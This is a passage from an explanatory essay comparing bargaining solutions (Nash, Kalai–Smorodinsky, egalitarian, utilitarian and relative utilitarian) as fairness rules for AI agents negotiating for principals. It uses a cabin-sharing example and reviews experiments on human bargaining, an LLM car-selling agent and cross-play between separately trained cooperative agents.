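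Real improvements can also leave the rule's outcome unchanged. If we add a contract worth (100, 60), instead of (100, 70), to the first three, both parties' best results are still 100 and the line still leaves the feasible set at (75, 75), so the outcome stays the same. The Nash solution moves to the new contract, which raises the total from 150 to 160. Neither party gains under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although Deng argues that at least one should profit from an improvement like this.

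### One percentage for both principals

A principal who was not at the negotiation needs a way to judge the result. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ana's agent can report that it got 56% of the best possible gain for her, and that Ben's agent got the same percentage for him. Under the Nash solution, the figures would be 50% for Ana and 62.5% for Ben, and the agent would have to explain the difference in terms of products of utilities.

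The percentage has a definite meaning because utilities come from choices among gambles. Ana would be indifferent between her share of the cabin and a five-in-nine chance of getting all ten weekends, or else none. Ben would be indifferent between his share and the same chance of getting his eight weekends, or else none.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same percentage of their best possible gain. When there are two parties and they can agree to a lottery between deals, that percentage is at least 50, because tossing a coin between their favourite deals would give each of them at least half of their best gain. The Nash solution also guarantees each party at least 50%, but their percentages can differ.

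Mistakes about a principal's attitude to risk may also do less harm under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the risk-averse country gets a rate of 0.38 under this rule, compared with 1/3 under the Nash solution. A risk-neutral country would get 1/2 under either. An agent that wrongly treated its principal as risk-averse would therefore give away less than it would under the Nash solution.

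However, each principal can check only half of the report. Ana knows what ten weekends are worth to her, but she has to trust what she is told about Ben's range. Equal percentages can also hide very unequal stakes, since 56% of a trivial gain looks the same as 56% of a vital one.

The rule also suits a mediator better than an agent bargaining on its own. Kıbrıs mentions a game by Hervé Moulin (1984) whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but someone has to set up that game and get both sides to play it. Taking turns making offers leads to the Nash solution under the conditions Binmore and colleagues described, so Ben's agent would give something up by volunteering to settle for 4.4 weekends.

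### What people agree to

Some laboratory evidence favours the rule. *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, 2021) cites a 1978 study by Heckathorn in which people were more likely to reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than the Nash solution. But it also cites a 2020 study by Navarro and Veszteg in which both rules predicted agreements poorly and there was little support for scale invariance.

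In their own experiment, 150 students bargained over a computer network as buyers and sellers. Each pair had two minutes to agree on how much of a good the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds but changed partners at random. On-screen sliders showed both sides' payoffs, in points, for any proposal.

One group of buyers had 315 tokens, more than they could need. In their negotiations, the Nash and egalitarian solutions both predict 51.5 points for each side, and the average agreement gave each about 51. Other buyers had only 60 or 30 tokens, too few to pay for the most valuable level of production. The shortage made utility non-transferable, because a buyer could no longer compensate a seller for producing more.

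| Buyer's tokens | Nash (buyer / seller) | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58.2 / 33.3 | about 60 / 32 | 41.7 / 41.7 | 42.1 / 40.7 |
| 30 | 54.4 / 19.6 | about 57 / 18 | 26.0 / 26.0 | 28.1 / 25.1 |

Duffy and colleagues compared only the Nash and egalitarian solutions, because they expected the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to respond to the shortage much as the Nash solution does. Applying the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to their payoff formulas gives the approximate figures in the table. With 60 tokens, the buyer can get at most about 103 points and the seller about 55, so giving each the same percentage of their maximum heavily favours the buyer. The students instead split the points almost equally.

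Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, cites this experiment as some evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But the agreements were slightly further from that solution than from the Nash solution, so they don't support this claim. The results support equal gains, at least among people who can see both payoffs in the same unit. Agents whose principals share no such unit could not equalize gains as the students did.

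### Taking disputes to a third party

Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, offer a different kind of support. They imagine a divorcing couple who use a bargaining solution to divide everything except one vase, which they ask a court to award at random. The court favours neither of them on average, but its decision slightly shifts the disagreement point for everything else. If that shift helps one party on average, that party has a reason to dispute the vase, then the cutlery, then the books. Kapeller and Steinerberger call a solution stable if neither party has such a reason. The problem could be worse for software agents, which can file disputes with almost no effort or expense.

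In their worked example, the disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1), the first party can get at most 1, and the frontier is the line u₂ = 1 − u₁/2. The Nash solution is (1, 0.5) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.73, 0.63). Suppose the court moves the disagreement point by 0.05 in a random direction. By their formulas, the second party gains about 0.0085 on average under the Nash solution and about 0.00014 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

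The example is unusually unfavourable to the Nash solution because the solution sits exactly at a corner of the feasible set. The court can move it along the frontier in favour of the second party but not the first. When the Nash solution lies partway along a straight stretch of the frontier, as in the cabin example, small shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

In a more general argument, Kapeller and Steinerberger prove that only one scale-invariant solution is completely stable. It sometimes wastes possible gains, so they don't recommend it, but they argue that any reasonable solution should give both parties at least as much as it does. They say only that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution "seems" always to do this. The argument also assumes that going to court is free, so a small filing fee would remove much of the problem.

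### How far apart the two solutions can be

For two parties, the choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky matters less than the dispute over axioms might suggest. Steinerberger measured the distance between solutions on a graph where the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are never more than √5/6, or about 0.37, apart, while the relative utilitarian solution can be about 0.71 from either.

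In the cabin example, the gap between the two solutions reaches its maximum of 0.37 if Ben can use only five weekends, when they differ by one and two-thirds weekends. With the original limit of eight, the gap is only about 0.09, or a little over half a weekend. Steinerberger does not estimate the gap in a typical negotiation.

Howard Raiffa's *continuous* solution falls between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. It starts at the disagreement point and divides the gains in tiny steps, each in proportion to what the parties could still gain. When Ben can use only five weekends, it gives him about 4, compared with 5 under Nash and 3.3 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

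### Three or more parties

The rule is much less reliable with larger groups. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, gives an example that fits three friends, Ana, Ben and Cleo, choosing between two plans. One plan is worth 1 each to Ben and Cleo and nothing to Ana, and the other is worth 1 each to Ana and Cleo and nothing to Ben. The Nash solution is to toss a coin, which gives Ana and Ben ½ each on average and Cleo 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires all three to get the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is 1 for each of them. But Cleo always gets as much as Ana and Ben combined, so the fractions are equal only when everyone gets nothing, and the rule selects no deal.

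Roth proved that with three or more parties, no solution satisfies efficiency, symmetry and even a weak form of monotonicity, which applies only when nobody's best possible result changes. Any efficient choice between the two plans gives Cleo 1. If the feasible set grows to include every division of a total of up to 2 in which nobody gets more than 1, the problem becomes symmetric, so an efficient, symmetric solution must give each party 2/3. Cleo loses a third even though the feasible set grew and everyone's best possible result is still 1.

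If Cleo can throw away part of her gain, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives all three ½. That is better than nothing, but it wastes half of what Cleo could have had without taking anything from the other two. A mediator could let her keep that half, but then the three would no longer get equal percentages and, by Roth's theorem, the rule would no longer be monotonic.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, describe a failure that could easily occur in a scheduling service. Suppose Cleo works nights, and any meeting time useful to her is useless to Ana and Ben. If the three can't use lotteries or take turns, requiring equal fractions again means no meeting, even though Ana and Ben could have met without her. In less extreme cases, where Cleo can gain only if the others give up a lot, the rule leaves everyone with a very small gain.

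Parties who want the same thing cause a further difficulty. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers three parties, two of whom have identical preferences, dividing a surplus of 1 between the pair's shared goal and the third party's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the shared goal, because it maximizes the product of the parties' gains and the pair's gain enters that product twice. Treutlein thinks an even split shortchanges the pair, since two people with separate goals would have received a third each.

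The even split could be an advantage on a platform that cannot tell whether two agents serve the same person. If Ana registered a second agent with the same preferences as her first, the Nash solution would raise her share against Ben from a half to two-thirds, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would leave it at a half.

### When no contract lies on the line

If the agents can choose only from a finite list of contracts, the line to the ideal point may not pass through any of them. Kıbrıs's formula for the rule suggests that they could then choose the contract for which the smaller of the two parties' fractions is largest.

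Maximizing the smaller fraction doesn't always produce a single answer. Suppose Ana and Ben can't split a weekend when they divide the ten. If Ben gets four, Ana gets 60% of her best result and Ben gets 50% of his. If Ben gets five, Ana gets 50% and Ben gets 62.5%. The smaller fraction is 50% in both cases and lower in every other division. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025), which covers cases where lotteries are impossible or forbidden, allows a solution to select several outcomes at once, but two agents filling in a calendar have to pick one. If they break the tie by comparing the larger fractions, Ben gets five weekends, as he does under the Nash solution, and neither agent can tell its principal that both sides did equally well.

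## The case for egalitarian and utilitarian solutions

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions divide the cabin's weekends the same way whether a weekend matters more to Ana or to Ben. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions take this into account, because both compare one person's gain with the other's. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) links this difference to two views of utility. Utilities can be seen as numbers that only describe a person's choices, or as measures of something concrete, such as what a person would be willing to pay. We can say that a deal gave Ana more than it gave Ben only if we take the second view.

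### Equal gains

The egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain over disagreement, and makes that gain as large as any agreement allows. In the cabin example, Ben gets about 6.7 weekends and Ana about 3.3, so each gains about 6.7 units.

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, supplied the axioms for rules of this kind. In the version that Kıbrıs proves, the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions. The first is symmetry. The second is a weak form of efficiency, which excludes an agreement only if another would make both parties better off. The third is *translation invariance*, which means that the chosen agreement stays the same if an agent adds a constant to its principal's utilities, though it may change if the agent multiplies them. The fourth and most distinctive is *strong monotonicity*, which means that neither party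 ends up with less if the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same.

The other solutions violate strong monotonicity. If Ben's limit rises from five weekends to ten, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts Ana's share from 6.7 weekends to 5. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's example, a new contract lowers Ben's utility from 75 to 70 under the Nash solution, but the egalitarian solution raises both parties from 75 to about 76.9. Under a strongly monotonic rule, an agent that finds a new option never harms its principal by mentioning it.

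To prove this, we use translation invariance to place the disagreement point at (0, 0). Let (k, k) be the best feasible point with equal gains, which is about (6.7, 6.7) in the cabin example. The square with corners (0, 0), (k, 0), (k, k) and (0, k) is a symmetric problem, so symmetry and weak efficiency select (k, k) there. The full feasible set contains the square, so by strong monotonicity each party gets at least k in the full problem. In the cabin example (k, k) is efficient, so neither party can get more.

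Kalai also used a condition about negotiating in stages. Suppose the agents first settle four of the ten weekends and then bargain over the rest, with the partial deal as their fallback. Under the egalitarian solution, Ben gets 2.7 of the first four and 4 of the remaining six, which is the same 6.7 as before. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution he gets 2 and then 3, a total of 5, although a single negotiation would have given him 4.4. His agent would have a reason to insist on stages, and Ana's agent a reason to refuse. (The Nash solution gives him 5 either way in this example.)

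These results depend on the units used to measure utility. Ben's share drops to 5 weekends if Ana's agent halves her numbers and rises to 8 if it doubles them. Ana's preferences are the same in all three cases, so the agents need some other reason to count each of her weekends as 2.

### Waste, and how to avoid it

Exactly equal gains can require the parties to leave something unused. Suppose Ben can use only five weekends. The best point with equal gains is (5, 5), where Ana uses two and a half weekends and two and a half go unused. Weak efficiency permits this because filling the unused weekends would help only Ana.

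The *leximin* refinement removes the waste. It first makes the worst-off party's gain as large as possible, then the second worst-off party's, and so on (Driesen 2016, *Truncated Leximin solutions*). With more than two parties, everyone's gain rises together until someone's can rise no further, and that person's gain then stays fixed while the others keep rising. Ben now gets his five weekends and Ana gets the other five, worth 10 to her. In the scheduling problem where Cleo works nights, leximin also lets Ana and Ben meet even though no time would suit all three.

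But leximin violates strong monotonicity. If Ben's limit then rises from five weekends to eight, Ana's utility falls from 10 to 6.7. Under the wasteful version, both parties' utilities would have risen from 5 to 6.7. The two versions differ only when one party can gain without making the other worse off. Most designers would probably accept the loss of monotonicity, since it would be hard to explain to Ana why her agent agreed to leave the cabin empty.

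The philosophical support for leximin comes from John Rawls, whose argument Chen and Hooker summarise. People choose a policy behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be, and the policy must be one they can still accept when they find out. Whoever comes out worst can accept it only if every other policy would have left someone even worse off. Rawls meant this for the design of social institutions, though Chen and Hooker think it extends to other questions of distribution. The argument also doesn't fully fit the egalitarian solution, because Rawls was concerned with how well off people are, while the egalitarian solution equalises what they gain from a deal. If Ana is rich and Ben is poor, equal gains leave that difference in place.

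### The largest total

John Harsanyi drew a different conclusion from a similar thought experiment in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He imagined someone with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the group. If this person is rational about gambles, they will maximise expected utility, which here is the average of everyone's utilities. A passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* adds that equal weights follow from the equal chances, with no extra moral assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Harsanyi with the first compelling argument for adding up welfare, a step that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick had taken for granted.

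Someone equally likely to be Ana or Ben has an expected utility of (20 − *b*)/2 if Ben gets *b* weekends at the cabin. That is 10 if Ana gets every weekend, 7.5 if they get five each, and about 6.7 under equal gains. Harsanyi's chooser maximizes this average and gives Ana every weekend, while Rawls's chooser picks equal gains because it makes the worst case as good as possible.

Ben, however, knows that he is Ben. The cabin needs his consent, yet the utilitarian solution gives him no weekends, which is what he would get by refusing. An agent that accepted this deal would gain him nothing. The result is also very sensitive to small differences in how much Ana and Ben value a weekend. Ana gets everything if a weekend is worth 1% more to her than to Ben, and Ben gets his full eight if it is worth 1% less.

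The cabin example exaggerates the problem because it assumes that every weekend is worth the same as the last. If Ana's first weekend is worth 2 and each further one is worth 0.3 less than the one before, the utilitarian solution gives Ana four weekends and Ben six. Diminishing returns like these are common, and they move the utilitarian solution away from the ends of the frontier.

Kıbrıs points out that the rule ignores the disagreement point. This protects Ben if Ana can rent a hut elsewhere, since her alternative no longer improves her deal. But the rule can also leave a party worse off than no deal. If Ben had an alternative worth 3, he would still get no weekends. The usual fix is to consider only agreements that both parties find at least as good as no deal. Ben then gets three weekends, but these only match his alternative, so he still gains nothing from the deal.

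### Whether gains and losses even out

A utilitarian can reply that nobody should judge the rule by one negotiation. Suppose Ana and Ben also negotiate over ten weekends with a boat, each worth 1 to Ana and 2 to Ben. The utilitarian rule gives Ana all the cabin weekends and Ben all the boat weekends, so each gains 20. If they instead equalized their gains within each negotiation, each would gain about 6.7 per negotiation, or 13.3 in total.

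Ana and Ben can also get this benefit if their agents negotiate over the cabin and the boat together. The egalitarian and Nash solutions then also give them 20 each, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution comes close, with about 20.5 for Ana and 19.1 for Ben. Strangers who meet once cannot combine disputes like this, so the averaging argument matters most for them.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) expresses the argument as a condition that a rule must give the same result whether agents apply it before or after they learn what they are negotiating over. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ana and Ben negotiate over the cabin or the boat. Before the toss, they could plan to give everything to whoever values it more, which is worth 10 to each on average. The egalitarian solution selects this plan if the agents apply it before the toss, but gives each of them only 6.7 if they apply it afterwards.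 Roger Myerson used the condition in 1981 to derive the utilitarian rule, and Omer Baris adapted it in 2018 for utilities without a common scale.

The gains even out sooner for people who negotiate more often. Suppose a person negotiates with a different stranger each time over how to divide ten weekends, with no limits on use. Each time, the person has a 50% chance of being the one who values a weekend at 2 while the other values it at 1. The utilitarian rule gives the person either 20 or nothing in each negotiation. After one negotiation, half of such people are worse off than under equal gains. After four negotiations, 31% are worse off, and after twenty, about 6%.

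These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to be the keener party. Someone who is the keener party less than a third of the time does worse on average than they would under equal gains, however many negotiations there are. If the agents measure keenness by willingness to pay, people with little money will regularly fall below that threshold.

Chen and Hooker describe a family of rules called α-fairness, which runs from the utilitarian rule at α = 0 towards the egalitarian rule as α approaches infinity. For values in between, the rule maximises the sum of u¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − α), or of log u when α = 1, where u is each person's utility. At the cabin this makes Ana's utility 2^(1/α) times Ben's. Ben gets 3.3 weekends at α = 0.5, 5 weekends at α = 1, 5.9 weekends at α = 2 and 6.4 weekends at α = 5. Setting α = 1 gives the Nash solution, and it is the only value for which Ana's units make no difference.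 Chen and Hooker object that nobody has a clear way to choose α for a real decision.

### Rescaling each party from 0 to 1

Relative utilitarianism still maximizes a sum, but it avoids comparing Ana with Ben directly by counting each party's gain as a fraction of that party's greatest possible gain. At the cabin, Ben gets all eight weekends he can use, which is 100% of his best result, and Ana gets two, which is 20% of hers. The fractions add up to 1.2, compared with 1.125 if each had five weekends. Ana therefore gets three fewer weekends than under an even split, for an increase of 0.075 in the total.

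Peitler argues for this rule from the premise that an arbitrator should be as rational as an individual. If the cabin were free for only one weekend, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would have Ana and Ben toss a coin. But a person who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss is worth the average of the two. On Peitler's premise, an arbitrator can't insist on the toss either.

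Two axioms express this idea. *No benefit of randomization* requires that if the rule selects an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, it still selects that agreement when they become available. *Convexity* requires that if the rule selects two agreements, it also selects any feasible lottery between them. Peitler adds efficiency, scale invariance, a form of symmetry for rules that can select several outcomes, and a weak version of Nash's independence condition. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all six axioms.

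We can illustrate the proof with the cabin example. If we rescale the utilities so that the ideal point is (1, 1), the corner where Ben gets eight weekends becomes (0.2, 1).

1. Imagine a problem with only two efficient contracts, (0.2, 1) and (1, 0.2). It is symmetric, so the rule must select both.
2. Now allow lotteries. By no benefit of randomization the rule still selects both contracts, and by convexity it selects every point between them, which is the whole line x + y = 1.2.
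3. The cabin's feasible set fits under that line, has the same ideal point and touches the line only at (0.2, 1). By weak independence, the rule selects that point.

The independence axiom has to be weak because the rule fails Nash's full version. Suppose Ana can in fact use at most six weekends. She was going to get only two, so under full independence, losing the options above six should change nothing. But each weekend is now a sixth of Ana's range and still only an eighth of Ben's, so the rule gives Ana six weekends and Ben four. Peitler's weak version requires independence only when the ideal point stays the same, on the grounds that the ideal point makes the two scales comparable. That explains the reversal, but Ben may not find it a satisfying reason to lose four weekends, and Ana's agent has a motive to understate how many she can use.

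The appeal to rationality is also open to question. Many people think the coin toss is fair because it gives both sides a chance. Peitler answers that they may be valuing the public ceremony, using the coin to break a tie or guarding against a biased arbitrator, and that none of these reasons makes a secret coin toss better than giving the weekend to one person. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. But worries about bias are reasonable when a company's software is the arbitrator. Ana and Ben are also two people with separate interests, so it isn't obvious that their joint decisions should look like the choices of one rational person.

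Treutlein also points out that some rescaling methods, such as giving everyone's utilities the same variance, can select a compromise that leaves a party worse off than no compromise. Peitler's version avoids this by considering only outcomes at least as good as disagreement for everyone, but it can still leave someone with no gain. For example, when two risk-neutral people divide a dollar, it permits giving the whole dollar to one of them.

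Peitler also designed a procedure for an arbitrator who doesn't know the parties' utilities. Each side proposes an agreement and states what fraction of each party's best result it provides. If the proposals differ, the procedure tests the one with the higher total. Suppose Ben's agent proposes eight weekends for Ben and claims that this gives Ana 30% of her best result, when it really gives her 20%. Ana can reject the proposal and take a 30% chance of having all ten weekends. That chance is worth 6 to her and the proposal only 4, so she rejects it, and the inflated claim leaves Ben with nothing. The procedure works only if the parties know each other's utilities.

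### Comparing two strangers

The egalitarian and plain utilitarian rules need an agent to judge how much a weekend matters to Ana compared with Ben. Sceptics think there is no fact about this for the agent to find. It learns each person's utilities from that person's own choices among gambles, and none of those choices shows how Ana's unit relates to Ben's. Even after years of observing both, everything the agent had seen would fit equally well with a weekend mattering twice as much to Ana as to Ben, or half as much. Driesen attributes to Nash the view that such comparisons are meaningless between strategic bargainers. In practice, if each agent argues for the scale that favours its own principal, they will be disputing units instead of weekends.

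Others argue that people roughly compare one another's gains and losses all the time, as when someone gives up a seat to a stranger on crutches. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds, and notes that economists need them to address questions of equality and distribution. Driesen adds that bargainers often decide how much to concede by judging how much the other side is giving up, and cites a 1974 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which subjects compared utilities. The students who split points equally in Duffy and colleagues' experiment did something similar, although seeing the payoffs on screen made it easy for them. These experiments show that people compare gains, but they don't establish that the comparisons are accurate.

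Some comparison of people's utilities may also be unavoidable. Treutlein shows that cooperating parties reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. In the cabin example, giving Ana and Ben five weekends each maximises such a sum only if one unit of Ben's utility counts as much as two of Ana's. A sceptic can reply that this exchange rate is a by-product of the Nash solution and that nobody has to defend it as a fact about Ana and Ben. That reply is fair for two agents that negotiated a deal themselves, but weaker for a mediator that imposes one, because Ana can ask why her gains counted half as much as Ben's.

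The two rules also need different amounts of precision.

| Value of a weekend to Ana, compared with Ben | Ben's weekends, egalitarian | Ben's weekends, plain utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| half as much | 3.3 | 8 |
| the same | 5 | any split ties |
| twice as much | 6.7 | 0 |
| four times as much | 8 | 0 |

Under the egalitarian rule, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves the result by up to about 1.7 weekends from the original 6.7. The utilitarian rule requires knowing only who values the weekends more, but getting that wrong moves the result from one end of the frontier to the other. An agent with a poor estimate would therefore do less damage with the egalitarian rule.

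The table also shows that the two rules move in opposite directions when a weekend matters more to Ana. The egalitarian rule gives her fewer weekends, because she needs fewer to match Ben's gain, while the utilitarian rule gives her more. If each weekend matters a hundred times as much to Ana because she sees her children there, the utilitarian rule gives her all ten, and the egalitarian rule with the leximin refinement gives her two. Equalizing gains is therefore unlikely to satisfy someone who objects to the Nash solution because it ignores Ana's need. A rule closer to Rawls's idea would start from how badly off Ana is without the cabin, which requires comparing Ana's and Ben's lives as well as their gains.

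### Finding a common scale

Money is the most obvious candidate for a common scale. An agent can ask what each principal would pay for a weekend, even if no one will actually pay. Peitler gives the example of an item worth $100 to one person and $50 to another. If dollar values are comparable between people, it seems reasonable to give the item to the person who values it at $100, but a scale-invariant rule would treat the two claims as equal. Peitler shows that dropping scale invariance and restoring Nash's independence condition to full strength leads to the plain utilitarian rule. But willingness to pay depends on wealth. If Ana would pay twice as much only because she earns more, her income helps her under the utilitarian rule and hurts her under the egalitarian rule.

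A points budget removes wealth from the calculation. Each principal gets 100 points to spread over whatever is at stake. Ana would put 10 on each weekend, and Ben would put 12.5 on each of the eight he can use. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution equalises their points, which gives Ben 4.4 weekends, while the relative utilitarian solution maximises the total, which gives him eight. A budget for a single negotiation stipulates that both parties' best results count equally, so it doesn't measure who cares more. A budget that has to last for a year of negotiations is more informative, because someone who puts many points on the cabin has fewer left for everything else. It also prevents anyone from being the keener party every time.

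Agents could instead count something that both sides can observe. Rawls proposed *primary goods*, the things any rational person would want, and Chen and Hooker allow utility to stand for whatever measure of benefit suits the problem. Two scheduling assistants might count hours of lost sleep, and separated parents might count days with their children. Such measures leave out differences between people. An hour of sleep may matter more to someone who is ill, for example. Ng favours the economist Francis Edgeworth's finer unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. That unit addresses the conceptual problem, but an agent has no practical way to count these increases in a stranger.

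### An agent that aimed for equal gains

Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, based an agent on the egalitarian solution and measured both parties' gains in money. The agent played the seller of a used car, who could not accept less than $12,500. The buyer could not pay more than $13,500, so equal gains meant a price of $13,000. The agent estimated the available surplus from the offers so far. GPT-3.5 then suggested five offers, and a search procedure chose among them using a neural network trained on simulated negotiations. The training reward was the smaller of the two parties' gains, but it was negative if the seller got less than an equal share.

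In 100 simulated negotiations with Shea and Yu's agent as the seller and GPT-4 as the buyer, the two sides' gains differed by an average of 12% of the $1,000 surplus. With GPT-4 as the seller, the difference was 57%. Shea and Yu then had 30 people bargain with both sellers. The average difference was 30% with their agent and 61% with GPT-4. Their agent also sold at a higher average price, $13,032 compared with $12,702. People rated the two sellers about equally as negotiators and about equally human-like.

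The human results leave out some failures. Shea and Yu removed conversations in which their system misread or misstated a price, including every case where it agreed to less than its minimum. They also removed deals that GPT-4 made below its minimum, and conversations in which a person walked away from a profitable offer. They warn that a buyer might find a way to exploit the agent.

Their test shows that a designer could make an agent hold out for an even split, which the language models of the time often failed to do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. The test also gives no reason to prefer equal gains to the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, since they select $13,000 too when risk-neutral parties divide a fixed sum of money. Shea and Yu suggested those two solutions as alternative targets for later work. Distinguishing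 the three would require a dispute more like the cabin, where the parties cannot compensate each other in cash.

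## The case against fixing one solution: adaptable agents and advocates

A reasonable developer could defend any of these rules. If one company builds agents that equalise gains and another builds agents that maximise the product of the gains, those agents will eventually have to negotiate with each other. One response is to build agents that can cope with a counterpart that follows a different rule. A more radical view is that an agent should argue only for its principal and leave fairness to the law and to whoever designs the negotiation.

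### Fair-minded agents that fail to agree

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers developers who train agents separately and then release them to deal with one another. The paper calls it *normative disagreement* when agents follow different defensible rules for choosing among outcomes that would benefit both sides.

In their main example, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Both get nothing unless they choose the same one.

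| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Both follow a fair coin toss (average) | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, the egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, and the Nash solution selects the coin toss, provided both players can see the coin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects the toss, which gives each player 75% of the best available payoff.

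If player 1's agent is utilitarian and player 2's is egalitarian, they choose different concerts and both principals get nothing. The principals also get nothing if we swap the agents' rules. Each agent then holds out for the concert that the other principal prefers, so selfishness can't explain the failure.

The trouble arises because the game is asymmetric. If the two concerts were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule (one that ignores which player is which) would accept a fair coin toss. Impartiality also excludes some demands in asymmetric games. With payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule favours the second outcome, so if player 2's agent insisted on it, the agent's developer could not defend this as a different view of fairness. Ana and Ben's dispute over the cabin is also asymmetric, but the five rules applied to it are all impartial, so requiring impartiality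 does not settle it.

### Training agents together and apart

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem on small neural networks that learned by trial and error. Two of their games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, have a single cooperative outcome that both players can accept. The other two are bargaining problems. One is a repeated version of the choice of concerts. In the other, two players move around a grid collecting coins. They can pick up a shared coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Each player can also, on its own, collect coins of its own colour.

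A utilitarian pair collects only shared coins. Stastny and colleagues compared the utilitarian rule with an *inequity-averse* rule, which subtracts a penalty for unequal rewards from the total reward. Under the inequity-averse rule, the player who benefits less from shared coins may sometimes take a coin alone.

Some agents used a version of tit-for-tat, learning one policy that does best by a given rule for sharing gains and another that hurts the counterpart, and switching to the second when the counterpart seems to cheat. Others used LOLA, in which each learner accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. A LOLA agent has no explicit rule for sharing gains, but it can end up following one.

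The researchers then compared games between agents that had trained together (*self-play*) with games between agents that had trained separately (*cross-play*). They scored results from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best possible outcome under at least one of the tested rules. In the games with one cooperative outcome, agents typically cooperated in cross-play. In the bargaining games, cross-play scores were slightly lower than self-play scores when the agents shared a rule and much lower when their rules differed.

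The coin-collecting game gave these cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents. An agent with both rules could switch between them.

| First player's rule | Second player utilitarian | Second player inequity-averse | Second player has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The clash of rules was very harmful in one arrangement (0.12) and harmless in the other (0.92). A likely reason is that the rules conflict only when the inequity-averse player is the one who benefits less. That player takes some coins alone, and a utilitarian counterpart mistakes this for cheating and punishes it. With the rules swapped, the player who benefits less never takes a coin alone, so the other has nothing to punish. Two agents can therefore follow different fairness rules without coming into conflict.

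These experiments show what can happen when agents follow different rules, but not how often developers would produce such agents. Stastny and colleagues discarded utilitarian agents that drifted towards equal payoffs in the concert game. They also gave every agent full knowledge of its counterpart's rewards, which real negotiators rarely have.

### Agents that can change rules

Their remedy is a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can follow different rules in different circumstances. Its developer gives it a set of acceptable rules. The agent starts with one and watches its counterpart. If the counterpart seems to be following a different rule, the agent draws again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that no longer looks like an honest disagreement about fairness.

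In the coin game, making one agent adaptable raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was adaptable. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no rule in common. If both agents accept both concerts and choose again at random after each mismatch, they waste one round on average before matching.

However, an agent that accepts either rule will end up following whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on. Suppose player 1's developer can build an agent that insists on Bach or one that accepts either concert, while player 2's developer can build one that insists on Stravinsky or one that accepts either. If we ignore the wasted rounds, the payoffs are as follows.

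| | Player 2's agent accepts either | Player 2's agent insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's agent accepts either** | (3, 1.5) on average | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1's agent insists on Bach** | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

Two adaptable agents get the Nash result without either calculating it. But an agent that expects an adaptable counterpart does better by insisting on its preferred outcome, which is Bach for player 1 and Stravinsky for player 2. If both developers reason this way, their agents get nothing. Choosing how adaptable to make an agent is therefore another bargaining problem, between developers.

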